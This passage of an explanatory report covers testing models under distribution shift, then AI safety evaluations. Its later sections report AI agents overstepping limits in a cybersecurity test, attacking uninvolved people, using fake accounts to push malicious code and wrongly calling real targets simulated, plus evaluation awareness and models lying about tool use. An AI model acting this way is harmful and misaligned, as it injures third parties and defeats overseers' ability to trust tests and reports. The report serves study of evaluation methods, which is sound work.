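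Two smaller models in the same study show that the model with the higher standard test score can be less accurate on shifted data. ResNet-34, trained on ImageNet, scored 73.3% on the standard test, compared with 59.8% for a small version of CLIP. On natural shifts, ResNet-34 kept 42.3% of its accuracy and the small CLIP kept 70.7%, so the small CLIP was more accurate there, at about 42% to 31%.

### When standard accuracy predicts shifted accuracy

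Such reversals were unusual among models trained on the same data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's standard accuracy against its shifted accuracy. (This is a different Miller from the one who wrote about standard errors.) On many shifts the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. The models ranged from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. Changing their size, training time or amount of training data moved them along the line but not off it.

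The line is straightest after a transformation of both scores. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The relation is then

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ slope × Φ⁻¹(standard accuracy) + constant

Across 219 ImageNet models, this line explained 99.6% of the variation in transformed accuracy on ImageNetV2 (R² = 0.996). Across 162 satellite-image models, tested on images from later years and on the worst-performing region of the world, it explained 98.4%.

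A simple mathematical model produces such a line. Suppose the inputs from two categories form two round clouds, each with spread σ, and a classifier separates them with a straight boundary. If m is the distance from the boundary to the centre of each cloud, the classifier's accuracy is Φ(m/σ). Now let the shift multiply the distance by a and the spread by c. The accuracy becomes Φ(am/cσ), so

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (a/c) × Φ⁻¹(standard accuracy)

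With a/c = 0.7, a model with 84% standard accuracy would score 76% on shifted data, and one with 98% would score 92%. The clouds may also move in a random direction, but this hardly affects accuracy when inputs have thousands of dimensions, because a random direction is then almost certain to be nearly parallel to the boundary. This reasoning fails if the direction is related to what the classifiers have learned, as when an attacker chooses it.

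The mathematical model also correctly predicted one exception, which is that the line should weaken if noise changes the shape of the clouds. When Miller and colleagues added plain random noise to small photographs, the line explained only 44% of the variation. It explained 93% when they gave the noise the same pattern of correlations as the photographs.

When the line fits closely, the model that wins an A/B comparison on the standard test will usually win on shifted data too, but a small lead may not carry over. Suppose the line explains 99% of the variation and about two-thirds of the models score between 57% and 88% on shifted data. Near 75% accuracy, a model would then typically fall about 1.6 points from the line. The difference on shifted data between two models with identical standard scores would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so a candidate that leads by only 2 points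 on the standard test could easily trail on shifted data.

### Where the line fails

Miller and colleagues found no precise linear relationship between models' accuracy on microscope slides of tissue from the original hospitals and their accuracy on slides from a new hospital. Models that detected tumours with 95% accuracy on the original slides scored anywhere from about 50%, equivalent to guessing, to 95% on the new ones. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

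One reason for such failures is a misleading cue, a feature that goes with the correct answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the X-rays of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis to treat the condition. A model that relies on the tube scores well on such data but may miss collapsed lungs in patients not yet treated.

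*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a toy simulation. An object's shape determines its label, and its colour matches the label in 98% of training cases but only 2% of shifted ones. An ordinary model relied on colour and scored about 99% in training and 14% on shifted data. A model that used only shape scored about 85% on both. Someone comparing the two only on standard data would choose the first model, although it scores 71 points lower under the shift. The simulation reverses the link between colour and label almost completely, which few real shifts do.

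Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that many real datasets can produce a line even if misleading cues are common, because averages conceal the failures. In an invented example, a model with high standard accuracy scores 68% on 77% of the shifted images and 80% on the rest, while a model with lower standard accuracy scores 70% and 40%. The first model leads overall, 70.8% to 63.1%, even though it scores lower on the larger group of images.

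The researchers searched real datasets for such groups. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model classified correctly. They then used an optimisation method to search for the set of examples on which standard accuracy correlated most negatively with shifted accuracy. To check the result, they recalculated the correlation with models they had not used in the search.

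In a dataset of 71,433 chest X-rays from a hospital outside the training data, the correlation between models' standard accuracy and their accuracy on these X-rays was 0.86. Within a subset of 55,000 images, about three-quarters of the total, it was −0.60, so models with higher standard accuracy tended to do worse on them. Subsets with clearly negative correlations made up about half of a dataset of online comments, but only 6% of a dataset of drawings and other pictures. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation. The most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so the negative correlations do not simply come from hard or mislabelled images.

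This is strong evidence that a single average can hide opposite trends, but weaker evidence about any recognisable group of patients. The search chose the images for their negative correlation, and the check used new models but the same images. The subset also looked much like the full dataset. For example, one category of lung-lining abnormality had a prevalence of 68% in the subset and 61% overall. A hospital could not use that difference to predict which new patients the more accurate model would fail.

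*ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for predicting accuracy without labels, found that these methods failed on groups defined by strong misleading cues. On groups without such cues, five of the methods ranked models fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. One of the five is a confidence-threshold method like the one Garg and colleagues proposed.

### Choosing the shifted test

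The choice of shifted data can determine whether a comparison reveals a problem. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on misleading cues. When these conditions hold, the "line", a strong linear correlation between models' accuracy on the original and shifted data, disappears. Most of the leading datasets they examined still produced a line, so they consider them unsuitable for testing this kind of robustness. According to Stanford HAI, they advise preferring datasets without a line and not averaging results across datasets.

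Average accuracy is a poor measure of a model that relies on a cue missing from the most important cases. If nearly every hospital's X-rays of collapsed lungs show a chest tube, a model that looks for tubes will be accurate at nearly every hospital, but the patients without tubes are the ones who most need a diagnosis. A test should therefore score them separately. The opposing view is that a cue which keeps working on new data is not misleading, and for a task in which no such group matters, a dataset containing the cue may be a good test, provided it resembles the data the model will be used on.

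The evidence on newer kinds of model is harder to interpret. In the study of hidden subsets, vision-language models that had received no training for the task showed only positive correlations on the selected examples, from 0.62 to 1.00, rather than the negative trend. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. The models' earlier training may have included none of the data, in which case the "standard" test was as unfamiliar as the shifted one, or it may have included all of it.

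Effective robustness is also hard to measure for large language models, because it assumes that researchers know which test resembles the training data, and a model trained on much of the public internet has no obvious standard test. The study's text experiments used older models, from BERT to GPT-2, which the researchers trained for the task. For a current model, a company can still measure how much performance drops from one named condition to another, as Romanou and colleagues did in *Brittlebench*, but it should not assume that either condition matches the training data.

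### Models that differ only by chance

A company may also train the same model twice and get two different levels of robustness. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the standard test but behave differently elsewhere. Several rules earn the same score, and chance determines which one each copy learns. A misleading cue such as a chest tube is a different problem, because using it can raise the standard score, so training favors it in every copy.

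Early in an epidemic, for example, infections grow at a daily rate of b − 1/D, where b is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this growth rate. A rate of 0.2 fits both b = 0.3 with D = 10 and b = 0.7 with D = 2. In the standard epidemic equations, the first pair leads to a peak at which 30% of the population is infected at once and the second to a peak below 5%, so early data cannot show which forecast is right.

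To test for this in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, from the same starting point, varying the seed and the method for setting the final layer's initial values. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. Pixelation and contrast are artificial corruptions of the images, applied at the highest severity.

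| | Standard ImageNet | Pixelation | Contrast | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% (0.1) | 19.7% (2.4) | 9.1% (0.8) | 25.9% (0.2) |
| BiT | 86.2% (0.1) | 55.5% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 were almost equal on the standard test, but their scores on pixelated images varied about 20 times as much. If those scores follow a normal distribution, nearly a quarter of all pairs of copies would differ by more than 4 points, which is the difference in robustness between models A and B in the four-score example. Detecting a true 4-point difference between two training methods on pixelated images with 80% power would take at least six copies from each method.

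The larger model was more consistent on pixelated images but less consistent on images with altered contrast, so scale did not solve the problem. Average accuracy varied much less on ObjectNet's natural photographs than under the worst corruptions, but two copies of ResNet-50 still disagreed on 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of standard images from the same categories.

Medical data produced similar results. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more in performance on images from a type of camera not used in the training data than on the standard test. That comparison used only 287 images from the new camera, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The researchers also built 1,000 versions of a genetic score for eye pressure by swapping genetic markers that carry almost the same information. The versions did about equally well on British patients, but their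 ranking on those patients correlated at only 0.135 with their ranking on patients from other backgrounds.

Part of any spread between copies' scores comes from the test itself, because a finite set of questions will happen to suit some copies better than others. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this effect from real differences between copies. In its experiment, 1,000 copies of each of two sizes of BERT, a language model from 2018, were fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimate for an unlimited supply of similar questions was only 0.21. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Real differences between copies therefore made up about 86% of the variance in the larger model's scores but only about 7% in the smaller one's, so choosing the highest-scoring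 copy of the smaller model would have been mostly a matter of luck.

### How equal scores can hide different rules

The clearest example of underspecification in language comes from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), which fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained model and used the same training examples, differing only in the order of those examples and in the initial values of the small classifier on top of BERT.

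On the standard test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. The researchers then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs constructed to test whether a model understands grammar or follows a simpler rule. The rule is that the first sentence implies the second whenever it contains all the second sentence's words. This is correct for "The doctor and the lawyer left" and "The lawyer left", but wrong for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

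| | Lowest copy | Average | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 83.6% | about 84% | 84.8% |
| Word-overlap pairs on which the simple rule is right | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| Word-overlap pairs on which it is wrong | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Pairs with subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |

Guessing would give 50% on each HANS row. Most copies did worse than that on the difficult pairs because they were applying the wrong rule rather than none.

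The standard test could not distinguish the copies because it contained too few pairs on which the two rules disagree. If the rules disagree on a share k of the pairs, and two copies' scores on those pairs differ by d points, the copies' overall scores differ by k × d. With k = 1% and d = 50 points, the difference is half a point, well within the 1.2-point range of the 100 copies' scores.

Later work on the same 100 copies supports the idea that they had learned different rules. Researchers can sometimes change one model's parameters gradually into another's without passing through a region of high error. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that grouping the copies by whether such a path connected them produced almost the same two groups as sorting them by HANS score. One group used grammar with some success, and the other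 relied on overlapping words.

Chance also affected stereotyped associations. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. Every copy's ratings correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. They then tested whether each copy rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to a sentence about a man or one about a woman, and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these preferences and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across copies. A company that tests one copy for stereotypes therefore can't assume that the result applies to another.

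The BERT model in that experiment has 340 million parameters, far fewer than current large language models, so the spreads may differ in size for current models. The k × d calculation still applies, because it depends on the test and not on the model. A developer who picks a fine-tuned model by its standard score alone leaves its behaviour on rare kinds of input partly to chance.

Training a large current model from scratch 100 times would be far too expensive, but fine-tuning several copies may be affordable. A company could fine-tune five copies of its candidate, choose one by its score on half of the stress-test items, and use the other half to measure how robust that copy is. It should then deploy that exact copy. If it later retrains the model, even on the same data, it needs to repeat the stress test.

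### Realism and knowledge of cause

Natural data contain combinations of changes that an experimenter might never think to create. Slides from a new hospital, for example, can differ in staining, scanner and patients at once. Comparing models on those slides tests them under the conditions they would face at that hospital, provided that later slides from there are similar. Because the changes occur together, a fall in accuracy doesn't show which of them caused it, or whether the new cases are just harder.

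Further experiments can recover some of this information. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, did worse on newly collected versions of it. To find out why, Miller and colleagues tested models trained on ImageNet but never on CIFAR-10, so their training gave them no particular advantage on the original photographs. Their performance on the new photographs still dropped, but by less. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on the original data, and part from the new photographs being harder.

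They also trained the tumour models on slides with strong artificial alterations. The variation at the new hospital became much smaller but did not disappear, which suggests that the models had depended partly on features that the alterations disrupt. The experiment did not identify those features. An engineer who suspected staining would have to alter only the stain on the same slides and compare the results.

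Datasets built around a known event offer a compromise. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, where the date and main cause of the change are known. Even then, other things change too. During a pandemic, hospitals admit different patients and doctors may order different tests, so either change could explain a model's lower accuracy.

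## Experiments that change an agent's task or surroundings

An experimenter who tests an agent can build its surroundings and change one fact in them, whereas records from a new hospital may differ from the original records in many ways at once. Each condition is a whole scenario, made up of the instructions, the tools and their responses, the files, the permissions and any people the agent deals with. The experimenter might reword the instructions, make a search tool fail on its third use, or move a file that the agent needs.

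### Comparing whole runs

Small differences in per-step accuracy can compound over a run. Suppose a task takes 50 independent steps and a mistake at any step ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, of its tasks. A tool fault that lowers per-step accuracy to 98% reduces that to 36%. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, which reduces the loss. But a mistake near the start can also make later ones more likely, because later steps build on the error.

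Comparing two models on the same test controls less when they act as agents than when they answer questions. Two models answering the same question read the same text, but two agents given the same task share only a starting point, because each then sees the results of its own actions. If the search tool is set to fail on its third use, an agent that searches only twice never encounters the fault. The experimenter should still count that run, because avoiding the fault may be one of the agent's strengths.

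Average scores, such as those in *AgentPerturb*, show which agent completes more work under each condition, but not whether an agent that completes a task once will complete it again.

### Average success and consistency

If an agent succeeds in 80% of its runs and a company uses it for one task every weekday, the probability that it completes all five tasks in a week is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, assuming the runs are independent.

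Runs are often not independent, partly because some tasks are harder than others. Let p_i be the probability of success on task i, and suppose that repeated runs of one task are independent. The expected share of tasks with five straight successes is the average of p_i⁵, and

average of p_i⁵ ≥ (average of p_i)⁵

With an average of 80%, the share is therefore at least 33%. It reaches 80% if the agent always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Runs of the same task can also affect one another. A service outage may ruin several in a row, and files left over from one run may help or hinder the next.

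The table compares two invented agents, with and without a tool fault. Agent A solves the same tasks every time, while agent B is equally likely to fail at any task.

| | Average, normal tool | Five in a row, normal tool | Average, faulty tool | Five in a row, faulty tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent B | 80% | 33% | 70% | 17% |

With the faulty tool, B does better on average, but A is far more consistent. A company that can check each result and rerun the agent may prefer B. If nobody checks the results and a single failure would do serious harm, A is safer, as long as the company knows which tasks A can do.

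Measuring an agent's consistency requires running each task several times. If the agent succeeds in c of n runs, an unbiased estimate of the probability of k successes in a row is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the fraction of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. For eight successes in ten runs and k = 5, this is 56/252, or 22%. Raising the observed 80% to the fifth power gives 33%, but this method overestimates the probability on average, because overestimating the success rate raises its fifth power by more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

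### Replaying an incident with different facts

Scenario experiments can also test an agent's conduct, such as whether it respects the limits of its task. A detailed example began with an accident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters.

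XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times, and ten runs included such actions. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press for its approval. The code was never approved, and AISI found no real-world harm.

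Some of the tests also had a configuration fault: the instructions prohibited access to the network needed for the intended solution. In seven of ten Mythos 5 runs with this fault, the agent tried to attack the forbidden network. Measuring how much the fault contributed to these attempts would require matched runs that differ only in the fault.

During the worst run, Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. Their experiment relied on the summary that a model normally writes, and continues from, when the record of a run grows too long for it to read.

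The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They first replaced wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then added between 0 and 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets and that the agent was on the live internet. A model continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access supplied the results of its actions. The researchers ran each of ten models 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, for a total of 2,250 runs. In 42% of the runs, the model completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer, which the researchers counted as continuing the attack.

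In a separate part of the experiment, models received the same summaries but had to answer direct questions instead of continuing. From about four clarifications onward, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But when it was allowed to continue, it attacked in all 25 runs even with 16 clarifications. If the runs are independent, the true attack rate in that condition is at least 89%, with 95% confidence.

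An explicit order reduced attacks much more than the factual clarifications did. When the researchers added a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs. That 12% rate is still a serious failure after a direct prohibition, and with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The clarifications may have had little effect partly because the summary still listed the attack among the next steps of a plan already in progress.

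Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) independently examined the same incident and replayed the run from several points. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports the results of those replays.

| Start of the replay | Outcome | Original record | Edited record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Mythos 5 began it | 83% | 13% |
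| During the attack | Mythos 5 stopped by itself | 2% | 5% |

The edit lowered the attack rate by 70 points when made before the attack, but raised the stopping rate by only 3 points when made during it. Anthropic suggests that an attack gains "momentum". This would also explain why AISI's clarifications failed, since its replays began with the attack already under way.

However, the two edits differed in content as well as timing. The early one changed the model's own reasoning to note possible harm to real people, while the later one changed the record to show that the developers were real. A model may act more readily on its own stated conclusion than on a fact it has read, regardless of timing. Trying both edits at both points would separate the effect of content from that of timing.

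Both sets of replays start from the most severe run in the incident, so they show what a model does in that situation, not how often it gets there. Other models also had to continue a record that Mythos 5 produced. This gives every model the same starting point but puts some of them in the middle of an attack they might never have begun.

### Conduct and answers to questions

Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models in their main comparison often attacked under conditions in which they said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, did not attack. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear mismatch between answers and conduct. A questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for running the agent, and its results can depend on how one question is worded.

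Mythos 5 also became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated as a run went on. The researchers found this by asking it whether the maintainer was real after every turn of its 25 runs with 16 clarifications. To see whether new evidence explained the change, they had another model, Opus 5, review the results of the agent's actions. In 18 runs, Opus 5 judged that the results counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise. It judged them neutral in six runs and supportive of a link in one.

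The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reaches conclusions that let it continue its task. All the invalid arguments they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the target was staged, though many human programmers keep such files. The researchers suspect that training rewarded this kind of reasoning when it helped a model finish tasks, but they lacked the information about training to test this.

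### One hundred other scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity tasks to test whether the incident was a one-off. Each scenario named a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers recorded how far each agent went toward attacking an uninvolved third party, up to an attempt to deliver malicious code. The table also lists the main reason the models gave, in their written reasoning, for not going that far.

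| | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
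| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Each model ran every scenario two to five times, so the runs are clustered. The standard error of Mythos 5's 60% rate is 2.2 points if repeated runs of a scenario are independent, and 4.9 points if they always end the same way. In either case, chance cannot explain the gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 made no attempts in 300 runs, which is compatible with a true rate in scenarios of this kind of up to 1% if repeated runs are independent, and up to 3% if they always end the same way.

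Equal scores can also have different causes. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5's stated reasons for not attacking were mostly practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8's score of 8% may be too low because 153 of its 200 runs reached the text-length limit before using all their turns.

GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never attempted delivery in these scenarios, yet both often continued the attack in the incident replays. Part of the difference comes from scoring, because the replays counted preparation as well as delivery. The replays also began with an attack in progress, while these scenarios began with only failed attempts. A model that rarely starts an attack may still continue one already in its records.

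eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports a separate Anthropic simulation in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs.

| | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's 100 scenarios, attempted delivery | 60% | 0.3% |
| Anthropic's replays from before the attack, began it | 83% | 0–13% |
| Anthropic's separate simulation, severely harmful action | about 80% | about 30% |

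The middle range covers several newer models, including Mythos 5.1. The newer model did better in all three experiments, which is good evidence for the direction of the difference in tests of this kind. The size of the difference is not well supported, because Mythos 5.1's rate varies from almost zero to nearly a third. Anthropic cautioned that its simulation does not predict real-world behaviour.

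### Evaluation awareness

A model may behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. If one model recognises tests more often than another, this confounds a comparison of the two, because the better score may reflect better conduct, better recognition or both.

Let r be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test, p_aware its attack rate in those runs, and p_unaware its rate in the others. The measured rate is

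measured rate = r × p_aware + (1 − r) × p_unaware

A test measures only the overall attack rate. A measured rate of 1% could come from a model that attacks in 1% of all runs, or from one that recognises 95% of tests as tests, never attacks in those, and attacks in 20% of the rest. The two models would behave very differently in a situation that neither mistook for a test.

Järviniemi and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for signs that they recognised a test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as intended, in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the task was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. The 2% figure misses recognition that the model did not write down, and the 45% figure may include suspicions that the question itself raised. Newer Anthropic models attacked less but also showed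 much higher awareness of being tested, so the researchers could not confidently attribute the improvement to better conduct. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed.

Suppose Mythos 5.1 were as inclined to attack as Mythos 5 but never attacked when it recognised a test. Recognition would then have to account for the whole fall in the attack rate, from 60% to 0.3%. If recognition were equally likely in every run, Mythos 5.1 would need to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs. If it recognised the test only in runs where it would otherwise have attacked, it would need to do so in about 60% of all runs.

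Anthropic has used models' internal activity to estimate their recognition of being tested in its own behavioural tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this activity connected recognition to a concrete choice in 35% of Mythos 5.1's transcripts. If the same were true in AISI's scenarios, recognition could prevent attacks in at most 35% of runs. A model as inclined to attack as Mythos 5 would then still have attacked in at least 25% of runs, so better conduct would have to explain much of the improvement.

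But the 35% may not apply to AISI's scenarios. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes an earlier model that privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts, and did so more often in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with high autonomy. A test that tempts a model to attack a stranger may also raise suspicion.

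A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated, but not that anyone is testing its conduct, can bias the results in the opposite direction. It may attack because it expects no real victim. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked more often than either earlier OpenAI model. Some of that increase may come from its disbelief in the simulation, since Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of AISI's runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. The attacks still broke the instructions, and a model's claim that its surroundings are simulated can be wrong. Mythos 5 had described a real person as simulated while attacking them, and Järviniemi and colleagues point to OpenAI's finding that models sometimes state that they are in a simulation during real internal use.

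### Separating conduct from recognition

The easiest approach is to compare runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it does not, but this can mislead. An obvious trap in a scenario may cause both suspicion and caution, so the two could be correlated even if suspicion had no effect on behavior.

An experiment would have to change whether the models recognise that they are being tested. Researchers could write two versions of each scenario, one with clues that it is artificial and one with as few as possible, and run both models on both. If the newer model's attack rate rose sharply in the version with fewer clues while the older model's stayed the same, recognition would explain part of the newer model's advantage. If neither rate changed, the models might behave the same way whether or not they recognise a test, which cheema calls evaluation invariance, or the remaining clues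 might have been enough for them to recognise it. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers would also need to check that recognition had fallen.

Telling a model that it is in a test is simpler, but tells researchers little if the model already scores 0%, because its rate cannot fall further. Telling it that the situation is real could be informative if the model believes it. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity could also try to suppress the signals associated with recognizing a test and see whether the model's behavior changes. As a control, they would need to disturb unrelated signals by the same amount, since any disturbance might change what the model does.

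AISI's replays come close to such an experiment for Mythos 5. The clarifications included evidence that the agent was on the live internet, but its attack rate did not fall, so it probably did not attack only because it believed the target was simulated. The replays do not show whether such a belief explains the newer models' low attack rates. For Opus 5.5, the researchers' reading of the transcripts suggested that recognizing the simulation may explain part of the improvement, but they did not compare matched scenarios with and without the clues.

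Anthropic's published results for a later model, Mythos 5.2, leave a similar gap. Internal activity connected recognition of a test to a choice in 43% of the model's transcripts, more than for Mythos 5.1, but cheema argues that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. The 43% could include cases in which the model behaved better because it recognised a test and cases in which it behaved worse because it expected no real consequences.

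## Replaying real use with a new model

In a replay, the developer takes conversations that users had with the old model, removes a reply and has the new model write another. Real conversations contain fewer of the clues that let a model recognise an artificial scenario. They also contain typos and long pasted documents in their usual proportions, so the experimenter does not have to guess how often these occur.

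The replays of the cybersecurity incident all started from one extreme run, whereas a replay of ordinary use starts from a random sample, so it can estimate how often a behaviour will occur. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used this method at OpenAI to forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave after release.

### From a stored conversation to a forecast

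The developer draws user messages at random from recent conversations. For each one, it deletes everything after that message. The remaining conversation, called the prefix, may contain several earlier messages and replies. The candidate then writes the next reply in a copy of the live service's environment.

An automated audit searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, which the developer adds to its list. For each kind on the list, a second language model, the grader, flags the replies that show it, and the share flagged is the forecast. The developer freezes the forecast and the grading instructions before release, then runs the same grader on the candidate's real replies after release.

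The forecast is right on average if users bring the new model the same mix of conversations they brought the old one, and if the new model behaves in the copied environment as it would in the real one.

### Forecasts for the GPT-5 series

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from between August 2025 and March 2026, all from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The researchers left out business customers, developers who use the models through their own software, and conversations with attached files. They forecast the rates of 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search.

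Replay was compared with two alternatives. One was OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts, real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The other was to assume that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model.

Difficult prompts existed for nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons across three model changes. The real rate changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 of them. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7.

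Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the scores tied and the prediction was no change. Excluding extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The ties show a real weakness of fixed tests, which can't distinguish between models once they all pass, but a harder set of extremism prompts might have removed much of replay's lead.

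Of the 14 smaller changes, replay predicted 8 correctly and the difficult prompts predicted 9. Developers don't know before a release which rates will change a lot, so they can't tell which of replay's predictions are reliable.

Replay also forecasts the rates themselves. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
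|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay worked well for lying about tools, where it predicted a threefold rise that could not have been predicted from the old rate. It failed worst on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, so assuming no change would have been much more accurate.

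OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a median error of 1.5-fold over all the forecasts. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, over 60 forecasts for three releases. Some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so any method that identifies the common ones will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates, with a median error of about 1.5-fold for both.

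The formal test gave the same answer. It scored each forecast p by how improbable it made the observed number K of flagged replies among N:

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better. Replay did better than the old rate on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Three behaviours largely determined this average. Replay's gain on lying about tools roughly cancelled its loss on fabricated facts, and its loss on calculator hacking made its average worse than the old rate's.

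Replay was more accurate than the old rate on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and on 3 of the other 9. The first result is weaker support than it seems, because the old rate is sure to be wrong for behaviours selected for having changed most.

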